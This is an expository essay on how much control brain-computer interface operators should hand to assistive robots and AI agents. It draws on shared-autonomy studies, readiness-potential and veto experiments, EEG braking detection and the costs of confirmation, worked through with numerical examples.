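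Javdani and colleagues noticed that the machine could do something useful in the meantime. Whichever bite the person wanted, the fork had to turn to the right angle and approach the plate. Their system therefore keeps a probability for every goal and chooses the action with the lowest expected remaining cost:

expected cost of an action = Σ P(goal) × cost of reaching that goal after the action

An exact solution would have to account for everything the machine might later learn about the person's goal, which is impractical to compute. The team used an approximation called hindsight optimization, which assumes uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next step. One benefit is that the machine never works against the user merely to find out what she wants.

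In the cup example, with the cups about 33 cm apart, moving the hand 10 cm straight ahead brings it about 9 cm closer to both. The machine can do this even when coffee and water are equally likely. But if the hand is directly between the cups, moving towards one means moving away from the other, so the machine gives no help until the operator shows a preference.

Users finished faster and with less joystick input than with Dragan and Srinivasa's method. They preferred the new system for the difficult feeding task, and said that the early help with turning the fork and approaching the food was the most useful part. For a simpler grasping task, they showed no clear preference. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) reports that an earlier version was faster and needed less input, but that users gave it mixed ratings and described a trade-off between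 speed and keeping control.

This approach suits our operator better than waiting until the machine is confident of her goal, because the first part of the reach commits her to neither cup. But like the model in *Beyond Accuracy*, the method assumes that her goal stays fixed, so it would be slow to respond if she changed her mind. The joystick results also may not fully carry over to brain signals, which are noisier and would take longer to reveal a preference.

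### The UCLA copilot

A team at UCLA tried similar help with EEG, where the signal is weak enough for assistance to make a large difference. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the team tested its assisting programs, called copilots, with three people without impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down. According to a co-author quoted in Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, the copilot infers intent from the decoder's current output, the history of control, the nature of the task and its surroundings, such as a video feed of the arm.

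In the first task, participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets and held it there for half a second. The paralysed man's hit rate was 3.9 times higher with the copilot, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the other three participants improved by a factor of 2.1.

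The second task used a robot arm above a table with four blocks and four crosses. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) reports a test in which each attempt involved moving one block to one cross. The paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 with it. The other three participants' combined successes in 80 attempts rose from 25 to 63.

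He did better in a longer test, moving all four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot. He could not complete this test without it. The rules probably explain much of the difference between the two tests. In the single-block test, putting the block down in the wrong place ended the attempt, but in the longer test he could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

It is hard to say how much of this success was his. The camera found the blocks and crosses, and whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm of the centre of an available block or cross, it went down and picked up or released the block by itself. He had to steer the arm above the table and close enough to the correct object, while the copilot handled the parts that demand precision.

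He still had to choose, and a rough calculation suggests that his brain signals affected the choice. If the arm had picked a block and a cross at random, with all of them equally easy to reach, it would have been right about once in 16 attempts, or twice in 32. He was right in ten of his 32. Some blocks were closer to the starting point than others, so a stricter comparison would give the same copilot random signals and count its successes.

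The team did rule out the possibility that the decoder was following eye movements instead of attempted leg movements. People usually look at the target, and eye movements leave traces in the EEG that a decoder could learn to use. The researchers therefore trained the decoder on a task in which each written instruction, such as "left leg", appeared at an unrelated position on the screen. Afterwards, they could not reliably recover the target's position from the decoder's internal activity.

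The results apply only to people with a usable signal. The team tested two other people with paraplegia for a day but did not continue, because their attempted leg movements hardly changed the EEG. It did not look for other movements that might have worked better. The man who took part could presumably have moved the blocks with his own hands, so the experiment does not show how the system would work for someone who needs a robot arm.

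### NI-ACT: one reading for the whole grasp

Li and colleagues gave the machine almost all control of the movement. They used recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets to command a simulated robot arm. One program, the encoder, turned about a second of neural activity into 128 numbers representing the intended direction. A second program, trained on demonstrations of grasping, received these numbers along with images from two cameras and replanned the arm's movement about every half second. The neural reading stayed the same throughout an attempt, which could last about 23 seconds.

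Each simulated scene contained three coloured cubes, placed in three of seven possible directions. The team demonstrated every layout three times, with a different cube as the target each time. The grasping program therefore couldn't learn from the images which cube to pick up, and had to rely on the neural reading.

The arm grasped the right cube in 69% of 132 new scenes when it received the intention as a simple label for one of the seven directions, and in 81% when it received all 128 numbers. Neither version ever lifted the wrong cube, so the improvement came from completing more grasps.

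The longer list seems to have helped the grasping program because of its format, rather than because it contained finer details of what the monkey intended. When the team replaced each list with the average for its direction, which removed whatever was particular to that one reach, the arm succeeded in 83 of 102 scenes, compared with 80 using the original lists. The experiment did not fully identify why the format helped. The size of the advantage was also uncertain. In one set of 30 scenes, it fell from six extra grasps to two when the team used other recordings.

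In a more informative test, the researchers kept the scene and both programs the same but replaced the neural recording with one from a reach in a different direction. If the images had determined the target, the arm would still have gone to the original cube. It did not grasp that cube in any of the 30 scenes. In 14 of them the new direction pointed to an empty space, so failure was certain. In the other 16 it pointed to another cube, and the arm went to that cube 13 times and lifted nothing three times. This is good evidence that the neural signal determined the goal. A similar swap would help answer the question about the UCLA copilot.

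The same result shows what happens when the decoder makes a mistake, because the arm responds to a misread intention as it would to a swapped one. The cameras do not correct the error, since the program uses them to guide the hand to whichever cube the reading specifies, and better grasping makes the arm more likely to complete the wrong action.

A single error does far less harm when the operator commands each movement than when the machine reads her intention only once. If the arm moves at 10 cm/s and the decoder updates every 20 milliseconds, one wrong update displaces the hand by about 2 mm, and the operator can correct it. The main advantage of reading the intention once is that such small errors don't add up along the path, but the operator then has no chance to correct a large error.

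The encoder identified the direction correctly in 90.6% of recordings it had not been trained on. The arm still lifted no wrong cubes in the main comparison, partly because the cubes were at least 90 degrees apart, so a slightly inaccurate reading would usually still be closest to the right one. If two cups stood side by side on a table, the same inaccuracy would be more likely to make the arm lift the wrong one.

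Electrode placement also matters when the operator gives the machine a goal. In one monkey's recordings, barriers often forced the hand to set off in a different direction from its target. Readings from the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, led to 102 successful grasps in 132 scenes, while readings from the primary motor cortex over the same period led to 70. An implant placed to steer an arm may therefore be in the wrong place for telling it the goal, though this comparison comes from a single session with one animal.

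In another monkey, the team used only brain activity from the half second before the signal to move, when the animal knew its target but was still waiting. That activity was enough for 20 complete grasps in 30 scenes. An arm connected to the animal in real time would have started moving before the animal did.

The neural recordings and the robot demonstrations came from separate experiments, and the monkeys never saw the robot, so they could not change their minds partway through its task. Li and colleagues list this kind of change in intention as something to test next. They also did not compare their system with an arm steered continuously by the same recordings. The work shows that one reading can be enough to start a complete grasp, but not that a person would do better with this method than by steering.

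### Neuralink and the Grok agent

Neuralink's prototype delegates much more than a grasp. The company's engineers spent a 72-hour session at the home of a man with ALS who can no longer move or speak unaided. According to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*, he says "Hey Neuralink" in his head and formulates a task, and Grok then takes control of the computer's operating system to carry it out. DonanımHaber's *İnsan beyni yapay zekaya bağlandı* reports that he also imagines speaking the instruction, and that the agent then works independently.

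The prototype makes two decisions before Grok starts. Automatic speech detection, which replaces the physical button, estimates whether the operator wants to speak. The wake phrase then marks what follows as an instruction for Grok. In the same session, he used his synthesised voice to phone his wife. If the system wrongly detected the wake phrase during such a call, a remark meant for her could become an instruction to software that controls his computer.

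The decoder then has to get the instruction right. The best published indication of its accuracy is the 5.8% error rate from another test in the speech trial. If that figure counts wrong words and the mistakes are independent, a ten-word instruction has about a 45% chance of containing at least one wrong word. The agent could often work out what he meant, but it might also carry out a reasonable task he never asked for if, for example, the decoder confused "show the draft to Anna" with "send the draft to Anna".

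Even a perfectly decoded instruction leaves decisions to Grok. "Reply to my sister and say I can come" does not specify the tone, the day, or, if the operator has two sisters, which one. A robot arm pursuing the wrong goal usually moves visibly, whereas a software agent can complete several steps before the operator has read one.

Chip.pl reports that Neuralink has not published figures on the prototype's accuracy or speed. РБК-Україна's *Управління iPhone силою думки* adds that no regulator has approved the implant. The demonstration shows that the connection works, but without error rates and delays, there is no basis for judging whether someone should rely on it.

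### How much to hand over

The first argument for more autonomy is that it saves the operator effort. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, describes a system by Douglas and colleagues in which several people coordinate several robots, using commands that range from direct neural control to high-level goals. More autonomy significantly reduced the users' workload without reducing accuracy, which matters to someone who would otherwise have to concentrate for minutes to get a drink.

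People also delegate to each other all the time. When our operator asks a carer for coffee, she doesn't direct the carer's hand, and she probably doesn't feel she has lost control of her own body because the carer chose how to move. A robot that needs only one command could make her more independent than one she has to steer.

But users do not always want the arrangement that performs best. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* discusses systems in which a detected brain state triggers a fully autonomous movement. These can outperform direct control through a brain interface, but users preferred to have more control. The reasons can be practical as well as emotional. Javdani and colleagues cite two studies by Gombolay and colleagues of people working alongside robots. In the first, people were willing to let the robot make decisions if the team worked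 more smoothly. In the second, they were less aware of what was happening when the machine assigned the goals.

The sense of agency, the feeling that one is the person acting, depends partly on how accurately the machine infers the user's intention. Farhadi and colleagues suggest that assistance based on accurate inference can feel like an extension of the user's will, while poor inference leads to frustrating conflicts. They also warn that systems that often override the user without a clear reason erode trust. Because good assistance can feel like the user's own action, the sense of agency is an unreliable guide to actual control. In the blending example, the arm moves as the operator intends as long as she is reaching for the coffee and the machine is steering toward it. She cannot feel that 70% of the command comes from the machine until she tries to pull back.

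Delegation also has greater drawbacks when the person cares how something is done. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, used Grok to draft some of the replies he posted online. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* asks whether he or the software was really speaking. Eran Klein, a neurologist who studies the ethics of brain implants, describes the choice there as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Smith might reasonably accept any wording in a supermarket order that gets him the right groceries, but in a message to one of his children, a fluent sentence that he would never have written is a mistake, even if its facts are correct.

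The operator's share of control can change during a task. Our operator has little reason to care how the arm crosses the table, so the arm can do that by itself once she has chosen the cup. Near her mouth, the cup's angle and speed matter a lot, and only she knows whether she is ready to swallow. She should have most of the control there, even if the last few centimetres take longer and she spills some of the coffee.

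## When the machine acts before the operator can check

An operator cannot immediately stop a robot arm that is heading for the wrong cup. The arm keeps moving while she notices the mistake, decides to stop the arm and gives the command, and then while the machine decodes that command and slows down.

### The time budget

Engineers can add up these delays to find out how far a machine will travel after a mistake. Take an arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second. The operator needs about 250 milliseconds to react to what she sees, and the decoder needs another 200 to recognise her command to stop. In those 450 milliseconds, the arm travels

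0.5 m/s × 0.45 s = 0.225 m

or about 22 cm, which is far enough to push a cup off a table.

The full distance is longer, because the mistake is not visible at first and the arm cannot stop dead. The arm may have to move 10 cm before she can tell which cup it is going for. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it needs about another 6 cm to come to rest. With v for the speed and a for the braking rate, the total is

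distance = distance until the mistake is visible + v × (reaction time + decoding time) + v² / 2a
= 10 + 22.5 + 6.25 ≈ 39 cm

In the earlier example both cups stood 50 cm from the hand, so the arm would stop about 11 cm short of the wrong one. That margin disappears if the stop command has to pass the same filter as every other command. Waiting for three high scores in a row, for example, adds half a second and 25 cm of travel, so the arm reaches the cup before it stops. The same happens if the operator looks at her visitor for a second before she looks back at the arm.

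Halving the speed cuts the total to about 23 cm, but the reach then takes two seconds instead of one.

Delays before the arm starts have the opposite effect. While the decoder is still gathering evidence, the arm stays still and the operator can abandon the movement without consequences. People rely on this ability with their own bodies. Mirabella (2012), in *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces*, gives the example of someone who is about to cross a road when a car suddenly arrives, and argues that brain-machine interfaces need the same ability to cancel. A machine that responds earlier to brain activity leaves less time to cancel. How much the operator loses depends on what the early activity means and how late a person can still call off a movement.

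### The readiness potential and Libet's clock

The readiness potential, which Kornhuber and Deecke discovered in 1965, is an obvious signal for a machine that is supposed to start early. Their first published recording, reproduced in Schultze-Kraft's *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (2016), averages the EEG from 512 left-hand movements and shows a slow negative change that begins 1 to 1.5 seconds before the movement. Until about 400 milliseconds before the movement, this change is equally strong on both sides of the head, whichever part of the body is about to move. It then steepens and, for hand movements, becomes stronger on the side opposite the hand. A machine might therefore detect from the early part that some movement is coming, but not which one.

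*Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) describes how Libet made the readiness potential famous. Libet asked people to move their right wrist whenever they liked while watching a large clock, and to report afterwards when they had decided to move. For unplanned movements, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. The reported decision came about 350 milliseconds later, which left 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet thought a person could still veto the movement during about the first 150 of those milliseconds, but not during the last 50.

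If these timings are right, a machine triggered by the readiness potential would act about a third of a second before the operator knew she wanted to act. The timings are uncertain, though, because the moment of decision is hard to measure. Lavazza cites an experiment by Banks and Isham, who played a sound between 5 and 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button. The later the sound came, the later people said they had intended to press, so they must have worked out the time of their intention partly from what happened afterwards. Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, notes that the potential began about 1,050 milliseconds before the movement when people said they had planned it. All the participants knew they would have to move soon, and he suggests that some of the 350-millisecond gap may come from planning that they forgot or did not mention.

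Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2019), in *Probing for Intentions*, recommend a method that Matsuhashi and Hallett introduced in 2008. Participants again move whenever they like, but beeps sound at random moments. If they are intending to move when they hear a beep, they have to cancel the movement. Otherwise, they ignore the beep. After about 300 trials, the researchers look at how long before each movement the ignored beeps came. They find a gap in these times because people cancelled the movements they already knew they were about to make. By this measure, people become aware of an intention about 1.5 seconds before they act, compared with about 0.15 seconds in studies that use a clock.

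Verbaarschot and colleagues think this tenfold difference fits an intention that develops over time better than one that appears at a single moment. They also tested whether the beeps distort the result, and found that in 16 people the beeps made movements come about 300 milliseconds sooner but did not change the brain's preparation for them. There is therefore no agreed moment of decision that an engineer could make the machine wait for.

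### Random drift that looks like preparation

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, question whether the early part of the readiness potential reflects preparation. They propose that activity in the motor system constantly drifts up and down. A person who has agreed to move at some point, but has no reason to prefer one moment to another, moves when that activity happens to reach a threshold.

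Their model is a leaky accumulator, which adds up its input while steadily losing some of the total. In its simplest form, the activity x changes at each small time step Δt by

change in x = (I − kx) × Δt + noise

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving that comes from the instructions, and k is the leak, which pulls the activity x back more strongly the higher it gets. Together they hold x a little below the threshold, and the noise determines when x crosses it.

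The slow rise in the average then follows from how researchers select their data. Studies of the readiness potential average only the stretches of EEG that ended in a movement. Similarly, if we averaged a river's water level over the hours before each flood, the average would climb smoothly to the top of the bank, even though on many other days the water had risen nearly as far and gone down again.

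Schurger and colleagues tested the model in two ways. They chose its settings to match how long people waited before moving, and found that the same settings reproduced the shape of the average readiness potential in 14 people almost exactly (r² = 0.96). They then repeated Libet's task but sometimes interrupted it with a click, which told people to press a button as fast as they could. If activity drifts, some clicks should come when it is close to the threshold, and people should respond to those quickly. In the half-second before the click, the EEG was more negative when people went on to respond quickly than when they responded slowly. The clicks came at random, so people could not have been preparing for them.

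If the model is right, a decoder that responds to the early rise will also respond to rises that would not have led to a movement. The arm would then start although the operator had not decided to move it, which is a false activation rather than an early start. In the model, a person commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, and Schurger and colleagues think a person may be able to cancel even after that.

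The role of the readiness potential remains an open question. *Suppress Me if You Can* (Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues, 2021) cites later studies that link it to the forming of a conscious intention, and others that doubt its role in preparing movement. The paper also cites a finding that the potential almost vanishes when people act on a deliberate choice between things they value, which has more practical consequences for robot arms. Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment instead of another, but an operator usually asks for coffee because she wants it. A machine that relied on the readiness potential might therefore miss the actions she had thought about most.

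### A game against a brain-computer interface

People may be able to cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun, whatever causes that potential. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues tested this in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2015) by having people play a game against a BCI. The fullest account is in Schultze-Kraft's thesis.

Ten healthy people each sat with their right foot just behind a floor pedal. The team had dropped two others, whose readiness potentials were too weak for the decoder. A green light started each round. After two seconds, the player could win by pressing the pedal whenever she liked while the light was still green. If it turned red, she had to keep still or she lost. Electrodes on her calf recorded when the muscle became active, on average 316 milliseconds before the pedal went down.

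In the first stage, the light turned red at random. The researchers used EEG recordings from this stage to train a decoder to distinguish the 1.2 seconds before a movement from the 1.2 seconds before a round began. In the second stage, the decoder checked the EEG every 10 milliseconds and turned the light red as soon as it detected a readiness potential. The players did not know this. Before the third stage, the researchers told them that a computer was trying to guess when they would move, and asked them to be unpredictable.

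| What happened | Random red light | BCI, players unaware | BCI, players told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player pressed while the light was green | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Player pressed after the light turned red | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Player began to move after red but did not press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Player did not move after red | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

With the random light, players moved after a red signal in about 3% of rounds. With the BCI, they did so in 35% to 39%, so the decoder was detecting upcoming movements. Whether the players knew about the BCI made no significant difference.

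The last row of the table is ambiguous. When a player did not move after a red light, the BCI might have raised a false alarm, or she might have cancelled a movement she was preparing. The team had anticipated this problem and made 40% of the BCI rounds "silent". In these rounds the computer recorded when it would have turned the light red but left it green, and the player went on to press. Many of the silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the calf muscle became active. When the light did turn red, hardly any movements began that long after it, most likely because the players saw the light and cancelled.

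To check this, the team trained a second decoder on a different sign of preparation, the weakening of certain brain rhythms before a movement, and applied it to the moments just before the red lights. Its accuracy was no better than chance for random lights (50.5%), but reached 58.9% in the ambiguous rounds and about 65% in rounds where the player moved. This suggests that at least some of the ambiguous rounds were cancelled movements, though the accuracy is too low to say how many.

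### Where the point of no return lies

The point of no return is the moment after which a person can no longer cancel a prepared movement. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues place it about 200 milliseconds before the muscle becomes active. When the red light came later than that, players could not avoid starting to move, but they could often stop before the pedal went down. Schultze-Kraft therefore describes a further point of no return, during the movement, after which players cannot avoid pressing the pedal. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* describes a similar limit in stop-signal experiments, where people could halt a movement after the muscle had become active, as long as the activity stayed below a certain level.

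Most of the 200 milliseconds is probably the time it takes to see a light and stop, because the nerve signal needs only 25 to 30 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the calf. The estimate should therefore depend on the kind of stop signal. Matsuhashi and Hallett, who used beeps and hand movements, put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds, according to Verbaarschot and colleagues. Part of the difference may be because people generally react faster to sounds than to lights, and because nerve signals reach the hand about 10 milliseconds sooner than the calf.

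Both experiments used an external signal to tell the person to stop, so neither measured how late she could change her mind without first having to see or hear one.

The figures also don't transfer directly to an operator with paralysis. In a healthy person, the point of no return comes before a movement of her own body, whereas a robot arm moves whenever the machine starts it. If the designer lets the arm start on a signal that comes 500 milliseconds before a healthy hand would move, the operator loses about 300 milliseconds in which a healthy person could still have cancelled the movement.

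### Whether to act on the early signal

Blankertz and colleagues, whose group in Berlin ran the game, conclude from it that designers should not use such predictions to trigger critical actions, because acting sooner takes away the person's chance to reconsider. They add that the point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next, and that a machine may be unable to detect when it has passed. Engineers therefore can't solve the problem by making the machine wait until exactly 200 milliseconds before the movement.

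The experiment gives good support for the first part of this argument, because the players cancelled movements that the BCI had already detected. A machine that acted on detection would have carried them out anyway. With an implant, detection can come even earlier before movement. In the NI-ACT experiment, the decoder could identify a monkey's target while the animal was still waiting for permission to move.

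The operator also seems unable to protect herself by suppressing her readiness potential. In their 2021 neurofeedback study, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues asked people to press a pedal whenever they liked, and after each press showed them a score for the size of their readiness potential. The participants had to find a mental strategy that lowered the score without changing the way they moved. After 300 attempts each, the 19 people in the final sample showed no evidence of having learned to do this. More training might have helped, and the researchers had warned participants that the scores were noisy. But the result agrees with the third stage of the game, in which players who tried to be unpredictable produced the same readiness potentials as before.

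It is harder to show that no critical action should ever start this way. The players cancelled because a red light signalled them to, so the game does not measure how often people change their minds unprompted in the last half-second. The harm from an early start also depends on what the machine does in that time. An arm that starts 300 milliseconds early is 15 cm further along. If those 15 cm are in the empty space in front of both cups, the early start does little harm, but if they end with the cup tilting at the operator's mouth, she may get burned.

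These considerations can be put into a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the operator really wants the action, B the benefit of starting early if she does, and C the cost if she does not. An early start is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (B + C)

For the cup of coffee, starting early saves a fraction of a second, but a mistake may cause a scald. If C is 50 times B, the machine should start early only when p is above 98%, which is more certainty than EEG decoders usually provide. The Berlin group's advice is sound in this case, but the rule leads to a different choice when waiting is dangerous.

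### Braking before the driver does

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers almost 28 metres every second. When the car in front brakes sharply, about a second can pass before the driver's car slows effectively, because she has to recognise the danger and move her foot to the brake. Her brain and leg muscles show signs that she is about to brake before the pedals move.

Haufe and colleagues tried to use this time in a 2011 experiment, which Blankertz and colleagues describe. Eighteen people in a driving simulator followed another car at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind it. About every 20 to 40 seconds, the car in front braked hard and they had to do the same. The team recorded EEG from 64 points on the scalp and muscle activity from the right leg. Using these signals gained an estimated 130 milliseconds over pedal measurements alone, which would shorten the stopping distance at that speed by 3.66 metres.

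A few metres make a large difference at the end of an emergency stop. Suppose a car brakes at 8 m/s² and would come to rest just short of the car in front if it started braking 130 milliseconds early. Without the early start, it would still be moving at

√(2 × 8 × 3.66) ≈ 7.7 m/s

or about 27 km/h when it reached the other car.

Haufe's team repeated the simulator experiment with 20 people in a real car on a closed test track and found similar brain responses. EEG and muscle signals again improved detection significantly between about 200 and 1,000 milliseconds after the brake light came on. Other groups have extended the work in simulators. Hernández, Martinez Mozos and colleagues (2018), in *EEG-Based Detection of Braking Intention Under Different Car Driving Conditions*, could still distinguish emergency braking from normal driving when drivers were stressed, tired or busy with extra tasks.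 Nguyen and Chung (2019), in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, detected ten drivers' intention to brake about 600 milliseconds before they braked, with 91% accuracy.

Nguyen and Chung measured how long before braking the detection came, whereas Haufe's team measured the gain over a system that monitors the pedals, so 600 milliseconds is not a fourfold improvement on Haufe's 130. A detection 600 milliseconds before braking must also come soon after the driver sees the hazard, which makes it less clear that she has decided what to do. The EEG pattern in Haufe's experiments combined a response to the flashing light, a P300 that reflected the light's importance, and a readiness potential for pressing the pedal, and only the readiness potential has to do with preparing to brake. A driver who has seen the danger may prefer to swerve, and Blankertz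 and colleagues acknowledge that this may sometimes be the better choice.

The rule above allows much weaker evidence for braking than for coffee. If braking early in a real emergency is worth 50 units and braking for no reason does 10 units of harm, because the car behind may run into the driver's, the car should brake whenever p is above 10/60, or about 17%. But emergencies are rare on real roads. Suppose a driver spends 30 hours a month at the wheel and has one emergency a month, and the system detects every emergency but also raises one false alarm an hour. It then brakes for no reason 30 times for each real emergency, so p is 1/31, or about 3%. To reach 17%, it could raise only one false alarm in every six hours of driving. The simulator produced around 120 emergencies an hour, so accuracy in such tests is weak evidence of whether a system could achieve this.

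The car could use the same signal for something less drastic, such as tightening the seat belts, as Blankertz and colleagues suggest. If a timely tug does 40 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the belts should tighten whenever p is above 2.4%. Even the system with one false alarm an hour would meet that threshold.

The car may not need to read the driver's brain activity. *Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving* notes that other researchers use sensors on the car to detect potential crashes. Such sensors don't have to wait for the driver to notice the danger. Haufe's 130-millisecond advantage is over the pedals, so it doesn't show that EEG would be faster than a radar that measures the distance to the car in front. The braking experiments show that waiting for the driver's foot can delay braking by enough to matter. They are weaker evidence that the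 car should read her intention, since a car that detects the hazard by itself may save the same time without an EEG cap.

### Stopping a software agent

With an AI agent that works on a computer, such as the one in Neuralink's Grok prototype, the operator may need far longer to intervene than the agent needs to act. Suppose he gives commands through a speech implant at 75 words a minute, the highest speed Neuralink has reported for its speech trial. A three-word phrase such as "stop right there" takes

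3 / 75 × 60 = 2.4 seconds

If the operator has to say a two-word wake phrase first, intervening takes 4 seconds. A robot arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel two metres in that time, and a software agent can send an email or submit an order in a fraction of it.

The system may also get the phrase wrong. At Neuralink's reported error rate of 5.8%, and on the same assumptions as before, it would get at least one of the three words wrong about one time in six (1 − 0.942³ ≈ 16%). The software could accept phrases that nearly match, but then it would also stop more often when he had said something else.

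An operator can say "stop" only after noticing that something is wrong, and noticing usually takes longer than saying it. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 30 seconds to read an agent's 120-word plan. If the agent carries out one step every two seconds, it completes 15 steps in that time. The operator then has to compare the plan with what he meant, which may involve opening an email or checking a date.

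A faster implant would do little about this. At Neuralink's target of 140 words a minute, the stop phrase would take 1.3 seconds instead of 2.4, but the operator would need just as long to read the plan. Few of the tasks people give such an agent are as urgent as braking, though. An email sent half a minute later is usually just as good, so B in the rule above is small, and the agent has little reason to act before the operator can check.

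### BrainCo's 200 milliseconds

Companies tend to advertise speed because it is easy to demonstrate. In July, BrainCo demonstrated its EEG headset with a robot arm that grasped a cup and picked up an apple. According to CHIP.pl, the company says the system sends the robot its instruction less than 200 milliseconds after detecting the brain signal. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure. BrainCo has not disclosed how accurate the system is, how many people tested it, how long calibration took or how often it gave wrong commands.

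Even if the figure is correct, it covers only part of the total delay. The measurement starts when the system detects a signal, so it may leave out the time needed to produce and measure that signal, which can be half a second for a brain rhythm. It also leaves out the arm's movement, because it ends when the system sends the instruction.

A short delay is also easy to achieve if mistakes don't count. A program that picked a command at random could respond in a millisecond. Real decoders face a milder version of this choice, because they can usually improve their accuracy by collecting more signal. Suppose one decoder responds in 0.2 seconds and is right 80% of the time, while another takes 0.7 seconds and is right 95% of the time. If the operator needs 5 seconds to stop and undo each wrong action, the average cost of a command is

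fast decoder: 0.2 + 0.20 × 5 = 1.2 seconds
slow decoder: 0.7 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.95 seconds

The slower decoder saves her time, and she has to watch the arm do the wrong thing only a quarter as often.

An accuracy of 80% is realistic for EEG. CHIP.pl compares BrainCo's claim with a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, in which 21 people controlled the fingers of a robotic hand by imagining finger movements. The system distinguished two fingers with 80.56% accuracy and three with 60.61%. All the participants had used BCIs before, and the researchers had excluded people with weak initial results, so a new user would probably do worse. BrainCo's system may use easier commands than single fingers, but nobody outside the company can tell without error rates.

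Low latency would be most valuable for stopping. In the first robot arm example, decoding the stop command took 200 milliseconds and accounted for 10 of the 22 cm of unwanted travel. A decoder that took 50 milliseconds would save 7.5 cm if it recognised the command the first time. If it missed the command, the arm would reach the cup before a repeated command could stop it.

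## Confirming, stopping and undoing an action

After the machine accepts a command, the operator can still prevent or limit a mistake. The machine can show her what it is about to do, ask her to approve it, give her time to cancel, move gently, stop when she tells it to, and put things back afterwards.

### Showing the action first

A preview shows the planned action before it has any consequences. *EEG-Driven AR-Robot System for Zero-Touch Grasping Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot arm whose user imagines movements to move between targets on a smartphone's augmented-reality display. A wrong choice can show up on the screen before the arm grasps the chosen object by itself. A robot can also preview an action by making a small movement towards the selected object before reaching for it.

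The preview should show the action the machine has selected as well as the decoded command. If a screen shows only the words "fetch coffee", the operator can confirm only that the command was decoded correctly. Outlining the selected object would also let the operator see if the camera had mistaken the sugar bowl for the coffee. Similarly, a software agent should show the recipient and full text of an email, rather than just a button marked "send reply". Farhadi and colleagues likewise argue that users need an accurate picture of what the machine will probably do next, so that they can anticipate when to step in.

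### When a confirmation is worth the time

A confirmation makes the machine wait until the operator approves. It costs her time on every command, including the correct ones, so it pays only if mistakes are common or expensive enough. Let p be the probability that a command is wrong, L the time a mistake costs her, and c the time it takes to confirm. The machine should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose 5% of commands are wrong and confirming each command takes 2 seconds. If a robotic arm fetches the wrong cup and the operator needs 60 seconds to send it back and start again, mistakes add an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 seconds per command, so confirming saves time. If the mistake is a wrong letter that she can delete in 10 seconds, the average is only half a second, and she is better off correcting the occasional error. Confirming saves time only when a mistake takes more than 40 seconds to correct.

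This assumes that she catches every mistake at the confirmation prompt. If she catches only a share d of them, the condition becomes p × d × L > c. For the wrong cup, confirmation is no longer worthwhile if she catches fewer than two-thirds of the mistakes.

The machine could also use a separate p for each command. In the cup example, carrying out a command with a 20% chance of being wrong would lose 12 seconds on average, and carrying out one with a 1% chance would lose 0.6 seconds, so the machine would ask about the first and carry out the second. This works only if the decoder's probabilities are well calibrated.

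This calculation should not include irreversible harm. If the arm gives the operator the wrong pill or scalds her, the loss can't be measured in seconds, and multiplying it by a small probability can make it look acceptable. The machine should always ask for confirmation before an action that could cause such harm. It also needs limits that hold even if she approves by mistake, such as not tilting a cup towards her mouth while the coffee is above a safe temperature.

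A robotic arm can also delay an action to give the operator time to cancel it, instead of requiring her to confirm it. She then doesn't have to produce another signal to approve the action, which matters if each signal takes effort. But because the arm takes no response as approval, it goes ahead even if she has looked away or the EEG cap has slipped. If it required confirmation, it would stay still. A delay is therefore reasonable for fetching a cup, but confirmation is better for bringing it to her mouth.

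### Why a second "yes" from the same decoder is weak

Asking twice seems to make errors very rare. If the decoder misreads 5% of commands and 5% of confirmations, and the two errors are independent, both go wrong in only

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of cases. But errors from one decoder tend to come together. *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities* points out that calibration data may stop matching the user's brain activity when she tires or when the electrical contact of the electrodes changes. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* adds lapses in concentration. All of these can last much longer than the few seconds between a command and its confirmation.

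Suppose the decoder has a bad session one day in five, with 21% errors, and makes only 1% errors on the other days. The average is still 5%, but the chance that the command and the confirmation both fail is

0.2 × 0.21² + 0.8 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0089

or about 0.9%, more than three times the figure for independent errors. Drift can make it worse still. If imagining a left-hand movement means "water" and "no", and the decoder has begun to read left as right, it will order coffee when she wants water and then read her "no" as "yes". The second question gives no protection at all.

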